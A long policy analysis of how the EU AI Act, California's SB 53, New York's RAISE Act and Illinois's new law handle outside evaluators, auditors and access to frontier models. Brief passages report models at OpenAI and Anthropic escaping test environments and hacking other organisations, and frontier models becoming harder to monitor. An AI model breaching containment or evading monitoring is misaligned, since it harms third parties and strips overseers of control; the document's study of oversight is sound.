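The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The first is to check whether the model's provider complies with the Act, if the information the Office has already requested is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts that supports enforcement. On either ground, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need the Board's consent.

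The detailed rules for these evaluations entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after enforcement began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Those rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow much deeper access than companies usually give evaluators. The Commission can request the model's parameters, its source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. It can ask for everything the company's own employees have, and more. This access is at least as deep as AL3, the highest level of model access that Charnock and colleagues proposed. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. A company that fails to provide access can be fined.

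The Commission can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. It can select them through an open call, from a standing list that it builds from such a call, or through public procurement, or it can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. The company can object that an expert doesn't meet the criteria, but it can't veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet them.

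The Commission applies a wider test of independence to the experts it appoints than the Code applies to evaluators. Under the Code, evaluators must be independent of the company whose model they test, so one that earns most of its income from OpenAI could still qualify to test an Anthropic model. When the Commission appoints an expert, it has to consider contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared owners, managers, staff and resources. A contract doesn't automatically exclude a candidate, but the most experienced candidates may also have the closest ties to the industry. METR and Apollo Research, for example, know frontier models well partly because developers have given them access.

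Unlike evaluators working under the Code, who can only report what they found, the Commission can also act on what it learns. In urgent cases where there appears to be an infringement, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

The Commission appointed the members of the new Scientific Panel in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. At the panel's first in-person meeting, on 23 November, members were still deciding the scope of their initial work on evaluations and on the main systemic risks. The Commission's account of that meeting mentions no qualified alert.

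### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission appears to have relied on written questions so far. In the summer of 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the inquiry as the first test of whether the rules could be enforced in such a case.

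The European Commission reports that the Scientific Panel contributed questions to these requests. The companies had to account for every case in which a model breached containment and explain whether the EU was affected. According to Uuk, by late November the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, there is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 92 to evaluate a model or appoint an expert.

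The order makes sense, because the Commission can evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it has gathered is insufficient. But formal investigations, which can lead to a fine, wouldn't necessarily bring in outsiders either, because the Commission can conduct them with its own staff.

The Act's exemption for research activities is also an obstacle, because both companies' incidents happened during testing. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Stanciuc notes that Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Commission may be unable to send experts to examine a model that a company is still testing internally, even if the model has already caused harm outside the company.

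Enforcement capacity may also be a problem. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted criticism of its pace and resourcing. The open letter to EU leaders asked the Commission to follow its requests for information with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

The AI Office seems to be preparing for more outside evaluation. It has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission's *Call for participants* also invites experts to advise on embedded evaluations, the kind OpenAI and Anthropic committed to in September.

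### Who could reach the risk estimate

| Outsider | Who picks them | Independent of whom | Could they reach the risk estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator after release | The company, using published criteria | The company | Indirectly, by disproving an assumption |
| External assurance provider | The company | Not specified | Yes, if the company includes it in the work |
| Security reviewer | The company | The company | Only the assumptions about security |
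| Expert under Article 92 | The Commission | Any AI provider | Yes, if the Commission includes it in the work |

The Commission's experts are in the best position to challenge an estimate. For a signatory's model, the AI Office should already have the Model Report, which includes the estimate, the reasons for accepting the risk and the safety margin. In the hospital case, the experts could time how long it takes to get past the filter, and the Commission could ask the company for its evidence on the number of gangs. The experts could then judge whether the results and evidence support the estimate of "unlikely".

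When the Commission is checking compliance, it seems to have a good case for reviewing a company's reasoning under Article 92, though the company might object that the article covers only evaluating models. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks, and it is hard to tell whether a company has done so properly without looking at how it reached its conclusion.

Since a word like "unlikely" is hard to disprove, the experts might do better to challenge the company's method for reaching it. Measure 3.4 requires signatories to use estimation methods that are at least state of the art. An assurance provider could apply the same standard before release, when plans are easier to change, but only if the company asks it to review the estimate.

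## California's SB 53: describing the use of third parties

SB 53 mentions outside assessors twice, and both times it regulates what a developer publishes about them. Under section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code, a large frontier developer must describe in its frontier AI framework how it "approaches" ten subjects. The fifth, in (a)(5), is "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of mitigations.

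Section 22757.12(c)(2)(C) concerns the transparency report, which the developer must publish before or when it releases the model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The developer can include all this in a system card, the longer document that many companies already publish with a new model.

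The framework sets out a policy and the transparency report records what happened with one model, so a reader can compare the two. In the hospital example, the developer might promise in its framework that an outside security firm will test every new model's hacking ability. Its transparency report would then have to show whether outsiders had any part in assessing this model.

The framework provision is the wider of the two. Assessing "the potential for catastrophic risks" could mean running the 40 practice networks or judging whether the results support the word "unlikely". The transparency report provision mentions only "evaluators". A developer that hired an outside reviewer to check its reasoning might have to report the review only if its framework called for one, as one of the "other steps" it took to fulfil that framework.

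Giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so early outside testing doesn't trigger the transparency report.

### What the text leaves out

The Act doesn't define "third party", but it also uses the phrase in its definition of deployment, where it seems to mean anybody outside the developer. On that reading, a consultancy that earns all its income from the developer would qualify. It is less clear whether a sister company would, because the Act has a term for companies under common control, "affiliate", but uses it only to add up a group's revenue.

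"Third party" could have a narrower meaning. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the Legislature cites in its findings, distinguishes third parties from "second-party contractors" and treats third parties' lack of commercial or contractual ties to developers as an advantage. By that usage, an evaluator paid by the developer isn't a third party.

SB 53's drafters evidently thought that a third party could be a contractor and could lack independence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis dated 16 July, describes an earlier version of the bill. That version referred to "a third party that contracts with a large developer" and required the developer to state whether the third party was independent.

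The final text of the Act sets no standards for an assessor's independence or qualifications. The developer picks the assessor and doesn't have to explain its choice. Assessors have no right to any particular access, information or time. A developer could give a consultant one afternoon with the public version of a model and truthfully report that a third-party evaluator was involved.

SB 53 also doesn't specify how to measure "extent". It could mean the number of organisations involved, the days they spent or the share of the tests they ran. A sentence such as "An external firm tested the model for cyber risk before release" might satisfy the requirement.

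The developer must summarise the results of assessments under its framework, but it doesn't have to publish the assessor's report. If the framework makes outside testing part of the assessment, the summary should cover what the outside testers found. But the developer writes the summary, so it could report that the model broke into 12 of 40 networks and leave out that the same firm got past the filter in two days, although omitting something important might make the developer's report misleading. Under the EU Code, by contrast, the AI Office sees any available evaluators' reports.

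Developers can redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### Can a developer say that it uses no outsiders?

Probably, although the wording leaves room for argument.

One argument for a stricter reading is that a company can hardly describe how it approaches "using third parties" if it never uses any. The July version called for the "extent to which, and how" a developer would use third parties, which allowed the answer "not at all", but the final framework provision omits the words about extent. The drafters also knew how to mark something as optional, since they wrote "how, if at all" elsewhere in the July version. Finally, the Act defines a framework as a set of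 protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and it directs courts to interpret its provisions liberally to achieve its purposes.

The permissive reading relies on the word "approaches", because a company that has considered outside assessment and decided against it still has an approach. The rest of the list supports this reading. Its first item, "incorporating" national standards, international standards and industry best practices, has the same grammatical form. If developers had to do each item as well as describe it, the Act would oblige them to adopt outside standards. In a second analysis, dated 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill quite differently. It said that the bill prescribes no particular standards and that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks, and it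 summarised the framework provision as a disclosure of "whether third parties are involved".

The permissive reading is stronger. The Legislature had just removed a duty to hire auditors, so it is unlikely to have meant to keep a broader duty, with no schedule or qualifications, in a list of topics for a document. The general simplification of the disclosures that September better explains the missing words about extent. Liberal interpretation helps less than it seems to, because the Legislature's stated purpose, "to create more transparency", favours fuller descriptions of outside assessment but doesn't create a duty to commission any.

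However, a developer can't leave out the subject of third parties. Its framework must cover all ten subjects, and its transparency report must address outside evaluators, so a developer that uses none has to say so publicly.

The question matters most for companies such as Meta that haven't already committed to outside testing under the EU Code.

### How a voluntary promise becomes binding

A developer doesn't have to promise outside assessment, but it must keep any such promise it makes in its framework. The Act requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their frameworks. If a large developer's framework says that an independent organisation will test each new model's hacking ability before release, and the company releases a model without that test, it has violated the Act. The size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation is.

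SB 53 gives companies a reason to be vague about their use of third parties. A framework that says "we work with external experts where appropriate" is almost impossible to violate. A cautious lawyer would prefer that wording, even for a company that intends to have outside experts test every model.

The ban on false statements prohibits some of the claims that vague wording would otherwise allow. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework. For example, a developer might state in its transparency report that external experts assessed the hacking risk, when in fact one consultant had spent an afternoon with the model. The Attorney General could argue that this misled readers about something important. The developer could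 reply that it made the statement in good faith and that it was reasonable in the circumstances, which is a defence under the Act.

A company can also drop its promise of outside testing. After a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It might drop the promise on 1 March, release a model without outside testing on 10 March, and publish the change on 31 March. It is unclear under the Act whether the old promise would still bind the company on 10 March. But the company would still be promising outside testing on its website with no intention of doing it, which looks like a misleading statement. Its transparency report on 10 March would also have to disclose that no outside evaluators took part. The company would be safer publishing the change first, and nothing in the Act would then stop it from releasing the model without outside testing.

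The maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to face these duties, though fines for several violations could add up. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit probably deter companies more than the fine does.

The Attorney General also has to find out about the violation. The public can compare a framework with a transparency report, but neither document would reveal that an evaluator's access was a sham. Someone on the company's safety team might know, and the Act protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations. The evaluator would certainly know but isn't protected. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out that late amendments removed contractors, including red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) and auditors,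 from the whistleblower provisions. The July version would also have banned contracts that stop firms doing such work from reporting catastrophic risks or violations to the authorities. Without that ban, a confidentiality clause may prevent the evaluator from reporting the violation.

### Risk from models used inside the company

Some of the most serious risks arise before release, when a company's own staff use a new model or let it work on their systems. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

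The Act doesn't require these summaries to mention third parties, so a developer doesn't have to say whether an outsider tested the model, saw the assessment or disagreed with it. Journalists can't easily find out, because the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish these assessments on their websites.

The framework partly fills the gap. The legal definition of catastrophic risk covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment, so a developer's description of the role of third parties should extend to internal use. If the developer promises outside assessment of internal use, it has to keep that promise. But there is no equivalent of the transparency report to show the public whether it did.

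### The audits that California considered

California twice came close to requiring outside audits of frontier developers. Under SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, auditors would have assessed whether developers complied with the bill itself, and a new state board would have set standards for the audits.

In the parts of his veto message that the committee quotes, Newsom complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. Lawfare adds that he thought the bill was out of step with the pace of the technology. His main objections had little to do with auditors. After the veto, he convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace,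 a think tank.

Their work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, which argued strongly for independent verification. It argued that developers can disclose only what they know, and that they can't fully understand the risks of a new and quickly spreading technology on their own. Third-party evaluation has three advantages over a company's own tests: thousands of people are willing to do it, their backgrounds are far more varied, and they have no commercial stake in the answer. The tobacco industry showed how companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence exists. The energy industry had simulations predicting serious harm from its products, and outside assessment might have led governments to act on that evidence sooner.

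Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, expanded SB 53 to put the recommendations into law. The first round of changes, described in his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* of 9 July 2025, focused on disclosure. A week later, he agreed to add audits.

From 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol (as the bill then called the framework) and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to determine compliance. The second question would have addressed the problem of vague promises. The developer would have had to give the auditor all the materials it produced under the Act and anything else reasonably necessary. The auditor would have needed at least one expert in corporate compliance and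 one in the safety of these models, and would have had to send the Attorney General a short summary within 30 days. An auditor that broke the rules could have faced a penalty of up to $10,000.

In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared relying on developers' own assessments to letting students grade their own exams. It accepted that few qualified auditors existed. People commenting on a draft of the expert report had warned that the market was immature, standards were lacking and access to models was difficult to get. The committee's answer was to wait until 2030, reasoning that a future legal requirement would encourage firms to enter the market.

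The audit clause was narrower than the argument for it. The expert report called for many independent people to look for risks that developers had missed, while the bill would have required a developer to hire one firm to check whether the developer had followed its own rules. In the hospital example, the auditor would have confirmed that the company ran its 40 tests and followed its procedure for estimating the risk, but would not have had to judge whether "unlikely" was a sensible conclusion.

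Other parts of the July version would have helped outsiders judge this. They would have required the developer to explain publicly why its evidence, or a contractor's, led to the stated results, and to give its reasons for releasing the model.

By September, the bill no longer included the audits or most of the detail about outside assessors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the audits first among the provisions cut or narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, likewise attributed the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

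| Subject | Version of July 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Outsiders' involvement in a model's assessment | Publish contractors' results | Summarise the extent of involvement |
| Assessor's access before release | Publish its time and extent | No rule |
| Assessor's independence | State whether it was independent | No rule |
| Limits on the assessment or on what the assessor may disclose | Publish their nature | No rule |
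| Contracts that stop assessors from warning the authorities | Banned | No rule |
| Highest penalty for a developer | $10 million | $1 million |

The Legislature adopted something close to one of the industry's requests. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups asked for a high-level summary of a developer's evaluations and of "the involvement of third-party assessments, if any".

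### Disclosure first, or verification?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, set out the main criticisms in November 2025. It called the law a good first step but opposed using it as a model for federal legislation. The law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI expected this to catch only fairly egregious cases. It also argued that a company could write that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks, and could drop a commitment by publishing a new policy.

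This is mostly right about outside assessment. A framework that said "essentially nothing" about every subject might not count as a framework under the Act's definition, and a company has to publicly justify material changes to its framework. But a company could have a serious framework that relied entirely on its own staff, and ARI's point about verification would still apply.

Supporters answer that disclosure has to come first. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the law as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* similarly presents disclosure as a way to gather the information that later policy will need. A state that required audits in 2025 would have had to choose standards before anyone knew which kinds of outside assessment worked, and companies might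 have kept buying poor audits for years because the law required them.

Anthropic supported the bill for related reasons. In a letter that the committee quotes, it welcomed disclosure requirements in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It added that most of the bill would formalise what leading companies already did. That is a reason to expect compliance, but also to doubt that the law changes much.

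The argument for gathering information before requiring audits is reasonable, but it supports the July disclosures better than the final ones. A legislature deciding whether to require outside assessment would want to know how long assessors had with each model, whether they were independent, and what the developer stopped them from testing or publishing. The July version would have required developers to publish all of this, at little cost compared with an audit. Disclosures under the final law may show only that a company used some outside assessors, or none, which gives legislators little evidence for designing an audit requirement. Delaying the audits until 2030 had also already addressed much of the concern about acting too early.

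### Since the law took effect

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the law's implementation for the Carnegie Endowment in *Trust but Verify* (November 2026). They defend its basic design, in which companies choose their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify the claims. But they write that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Basic choices were still open, including how detailed the frameworks should be. Requiring more detail would make it harder for a company to describe its use of third parties in one vague sentence.

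SB 53 does not let any state agency inspect a model, commission its own test or demand an evaluator's report. The Office of Emergency Services has to rely on what developers and the public report to it.

Interest in audits has returned. In October, LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California was among many governments that wanted mandatory audits, while lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. The state has also passed laws on approving and registering auditors, which an expert quoted by CIO Dive called a first step towards audits being required or expected more often.

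No enforcement case over the third-party provisions appears to have become public. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, the summer's most prominent incident. One likely reason is that most of the Act's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale.

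In mid-November, California sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. According to the Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The accusation concerns OpenAI's own precautions, not its use of outside assessors, so the case may do little to settle what developers must disclose about those assessors.

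An official review of the Act may not settle what "third party" means either. California's Department of Technology must make its first yearly recommendations by 1 January 2027, but the Act requires it to review only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and does not define "third party".

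## New York's RAISE Act: the same duty with more detail and a regulator

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no report has been due yet and only the text of the law is available to examine. Most of what it says about outside assessors comes from California's law.

The amended text, S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), lists the same ten subjects for a frontier AI framework as California's SB 53, including the use of third parties. Section 1421 requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" these subjects, while SB 53 requires them to describe how they "approach" them.

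The clause on transparency reports is the same in New York and California. A large developer must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and New York didn't add "in detail" to this clause. The Act therefore requires more detail about a company's general policy on outsiders than about what outsiders did with a particular model. Like California's law, it doesn't specify who counts as a third party, who picks the assessor or what access the assessor gets.

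### What the different wording could change

The words "in detail" matter most for vague frameworks. A sentence such as "we work with external experts where appropriate" may be enough in California but probably would not be in New York. The Attorney General can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", so a framework that has too little detail on third parties could be a violation even if the company has kept every promise in it.

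The Act doesn't define how much detail is enough. In the hospital example, a framework would clearly be detailed if it explained that an outside firm tests each new model's hacking ability for 15 working days, using a version without the filter, and reports to the head of safety before release. A framework that only promises outside cyber tests "before major releases" may not be detailed enough. The Act also doesn't specify which details to include, so a company could write a page about its evaluators' methods and leave out who pays them and whether they can publish.

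The word "handles" changes less. A company can "approach" a subject just by forming a view on it, but "handling" it suggests doing something, so a New York framework should probably describe current practice as well as intentions. A developer that never uses outsiders can still explain that its own staff do all the work, and why. The permissive reading of California's list also works here, because New York's list has the same items.

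The duty to give details may also lead companies to promise less, because their frameworks bind them in New York as in California. A cautious lawyer who can't be vague in New York might describe at length what outsiders did for last year's models, then add that the company decides for each new model whether to use them. Readers would learn more than from a vague statement, but the company would be no more bound to use outsiders next time.

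Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports identical. They cover the same subjects, but the difference in wording probably matters. New York's legislature copied California's list almost word for word but changed two words in the sentence that introduces it, which looks deliberate. But the amendments were meant to align the two laws, and a court could give that aim more weight than the change in wording.

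Most large developers will presumably publish one framework for both states, so Californian readers would also get the level of detail that New York requires.

### The new office

New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the new office in the Department of Financial Services as a protection that California's law lacks. The office, now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is still small. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in September. DIGIT opened an online portal on 10 November for large developers to register by 1 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce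 the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Under section 1428, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information materially changes. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, contacts and owners. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or has held one in the past five years.

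The list of owners could help the office judge an assessor's independence. If an investment fund owns 8% of a developer and also owns the firm that tests its models, the list would show the fund's stake in the developer, though not its ownership of the testing firm. The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", which might allow the office to ask which outside assessors a company uses.

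The office also has a say in when it receives summaries of catastrophic risk from models that a company uses internally. A Californian developer can replace the default of every three months with another reasonable schedule just by telling the state, but in New York the office has to agree to the change. This gives the office some leverage to seek outside review, for example by accepting a six-monthly schedule from a company that offers to include an outsider's comments on each assessment. Without such a deal, the summaries don't have to mention outsiders and aren't made public, as in California.

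From 1 January 2028, the office must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders. Its reports will cover safety incidents, anything else it considers relevant to frontier model safety, and any changes it recommends to the Act. It could therefore tell lawmakers how many developers used outside evaluators in 2027 and recommend audits if few did. California's yearly review of its own law is much narrower.

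Like California's law, the Act doesn't let the state inspect a model or commission tests that a developer has to cooperate with. New York still plans to do some testing. Shanklin (2026), in *New York will independently test AI models*, reported on 10 November that a state research centre would check AI companies' work. The state would then choose the evaluator, which neither state's law provides for. But the RAISE Act doesn't oblige a developer to give the centre an unreleased model or a version without safeguards, so the centre will have to negotiate for them or test what any customer can use.

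### Could the office require outside assessment?

Section 1429 allows the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would facilitate safety and transparency. The section's examples include requirements to provide further information after a safety incident and to send frameworks to the office. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable general power.

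This is probably enough for the office to define the Act's vague terms. It could define "extent" as the evaluators' names, the days they spent, the version of the model they tested, who paid them, and what their contract stopped them from publishing. New York would then require most of the disclosures that California's legislature cut from SB 53 in the summer of 2025. The office could also ask for evaluators' reports, as the EU Code does, or require a company that uses no outside evaluators to explain why.

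Redefining "third party" would be riskier, because the Act, like California's, also uses the term to define deployment. If the office decided that a paid contractor isn't a third party, it might accidentally change which models count as deployed. The office could avoid this by defining only "third-party evaluator".

The office probably can't require outside assessment. Its rules have to implement the Act's provisions, none of which imposes such a duty, and its additional power in section 1429 concerns information. The penalties also suggest that it can't. The Attorney General can sue a large developer over missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents, and failures to follow its own framework. A company that published everything required but ignored a rule to hire an evaluator wouldn't obviously be liable on any of these grounds.

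The office arguably has a broader power, because the section mentions safety as well as transparency and the legislature found that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". The office could also try to require assessments indirectly, for example by making developers publish an independent evaluator's opinion of each model, which they would first have to obtain. A court would probably treat this as a duty to commission an assessment. It would also know that the legislature had considered yearly audits and left them out.

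The office doesn't appear to have proposed any rules yet. Spangler reported Hochul saying that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", so she may expect it to go well beyond disclosure. Section 1429 doesn't seem to authorize such a requirement, so it would probably take a new law.

### The audit clause that New York dropped

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act on 27 March 2025. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required each large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the main section of the Act. The auditor would have had access to unredacted materials. Its report, signed by the lead auditor, would have assessed the company's steps to comply and its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible had enough authority, and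 listed any violations. The company would then have published the report with redactions, and the Attorney General could have requested the full version.

This audit could have gone further than the one California considered that summer, which would have checked whether a developer followed its own protocol. The main section of the New York bill also banned a developer from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An auditor can't fully check compliance with such a ban without judging the risk, which is an outside reviewer's job. In the hospital example, the auditor would have had to consider whether it was unreasonable to release a model that broke into 12 of 40 networks, with a filter that evaluators got past in two days. A cautious auditor might have assessed only the "steps"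 the company took, but the bill at least gave it a reason to consider the risk as well.

The second print, S. 6953-A, published by the New York State Senate, still has the clause in almost the same words, but the third print, S. 6953-B, does not include it.

The version that Hochul signed in December 2025 did not require audits, though commentators have disagreed about this. The amending bill identifies the 2025 law as the text of S. 6953-B, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which contains no audit clause and never uses the word "audit". Kilpatrick Townsend's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a law firm alert from January 2026, says that the signed version did require audits and that nobody had clarified whether the coming amendments would keep them. The firm probably worked from an earlier print of the bill, since the alert describes a public,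 redacted audit report that matches those prints.

The legislature had removed the audits before the bill reached Hochul. Her amendments removed the ban on unreasonable risk and a duty to record tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. But they also added both of the Act's current provisions on outside assessors. The December text didn't require developers to disclose anything about their use of outside assessors.

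The printed bills don't explain why the audit requirement was removed, but it had obvious practical weaknesses. It would have applied as soon as the Act took effect, 90 days after becoming law, whereas California's draft allowed until 2030 for a market of auditors to develop. It required an "independent" audit "consistent with best practices" without defining independence or setting any qualifications, although there was little agreed practice at the time. An auditor would also have had to certify compliance with a ban on "unreasonable" risk, a word the bill didn't define.

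Hochul made a similar complaint about the text she signed. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That text had no audit requirement, but her objection applies at least as well to the audit clause. She also wanted to match California, which was another reason not to restore the clause.

The case for keeping the audits is that without them the state has to rely on what companies publish and what their employees are willing to reveal. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, made this argument for independent examiners in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). He thinks outsiders need the same technical background as company researchers, or companies will "run circles around them". His argument doesn't answer the practical objections, but the legislature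 could have addressed those by delaying the audits and setting standards for auditors instead of deleting the clause.

The third print also dropped protection for whistleblowers. The original bill protected contractors and unpaid advisers who assess critical risks, so an outside evaluator could have warned the Attorney General without fear of retaliation. The final Act has no whistleblower provisions, though it leaves other laws in place. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the new office, but a company's broken promise of outside testing doesn't count as one.

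### Attempts to bring outside checks back

Less than two months after Hochul signed the amendments, Gounardes introduced S. 10373 (New York State Senate, 2026), which would add yearly checks by a "third party verifier". The bill would address many of the original clause's weaknesses.

| | Audit in the original bill, March 2025 | Verification in S. 10373, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider checks | Compliance with the Act's main section, including the ban on unreasonable risk | Compliance with the developer's own framework, the framework's clarity, redactions, and statements about risk |
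| Who picks the outsider | The developer | The developer, but only from accredited verifiers from 2029 |
| Independence | Required but not defined | No financial stake in either direction until 2029, then accreditation rules on conflicts of interest; the fee can never depend on the result |
| Access | Unredacted materials, as necessary | Everything sent to the office, unredacted versions of published documents, and anything else reasonably necessary |
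| What the public sees | The report, with redactions | A summary that the verifier publishes |

The office would have until 1 July 2028 to write rules on accreditation and on how much access developers must give. It could also bar a verifier's employees from taking a job with a developer for some time afterwards, which would reduce their temptation to please a future employer.

The bill is better on independence but narrower in what the verifier judges. The verifier would have to report any statement about catastrophic risk that was inconsistent with its findings, but those findings would mostly concern whether the company followed its framework. If the company followed its own procedure for estimating the risk of a major attack on hospitals and told the public that such an attack was "unlikely", the verifier might have no finding that contradicted the statement.

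Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright proposed a broader bill, the RAISE Act 2.0, at the end of October. StateScoop reports that state-licensed "frontier examiners" would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. The bill would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion over three years developing frontier models, including those that haven't released a product. An examiner could presumably ask whether 12 networks out of 40 supports the word "unlikely".

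Access would matter as much as the licence. Snyder pointed out that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only a few days and limited information from the company. An examiner under the same conditions could do little more than check the developer's reasoning against the evidence the developer chose to show.

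## Illinois: a yearly outside audit required by law

Illinois is the first US state to require an outside check on frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It applies to the same large frontier developers as the California and New York laws and imposes most of the same duties. Section 10(d) adds a new one, requiring each developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

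The Act doesn't require anyone outside the company to test a model. As in California, a developer only has to describe how it "approaches" using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Illinois therefore requires an auditor but no external evaluator. The EU Code normally requires external evaluators and leaves outside assurance largely to the company.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028. A company that first meets the thresholds after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. An audit report that finds a breach of the framework could therefore become evidence against the company that paid for it.

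### How the audit works

The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. No state body approves the choice.

The developer can't hire a firm if either has a "financial interest" in the other, and neither the payment nor its size can depend on the audit's result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would surely count, but an ordinary client relationship presumably doesn't, because the Act allows fees. A firm could therefore earn $1 million a year from the audit and $20 million from advising the same developer on tax and software, which would give it a strong incentive to please the developer. The developer can also change auditors every year, or hire the firm that tested its models to audit whether that testing followed the framework.

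The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet this condition by bringing in a few specialists. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which the Act doesn't specify.

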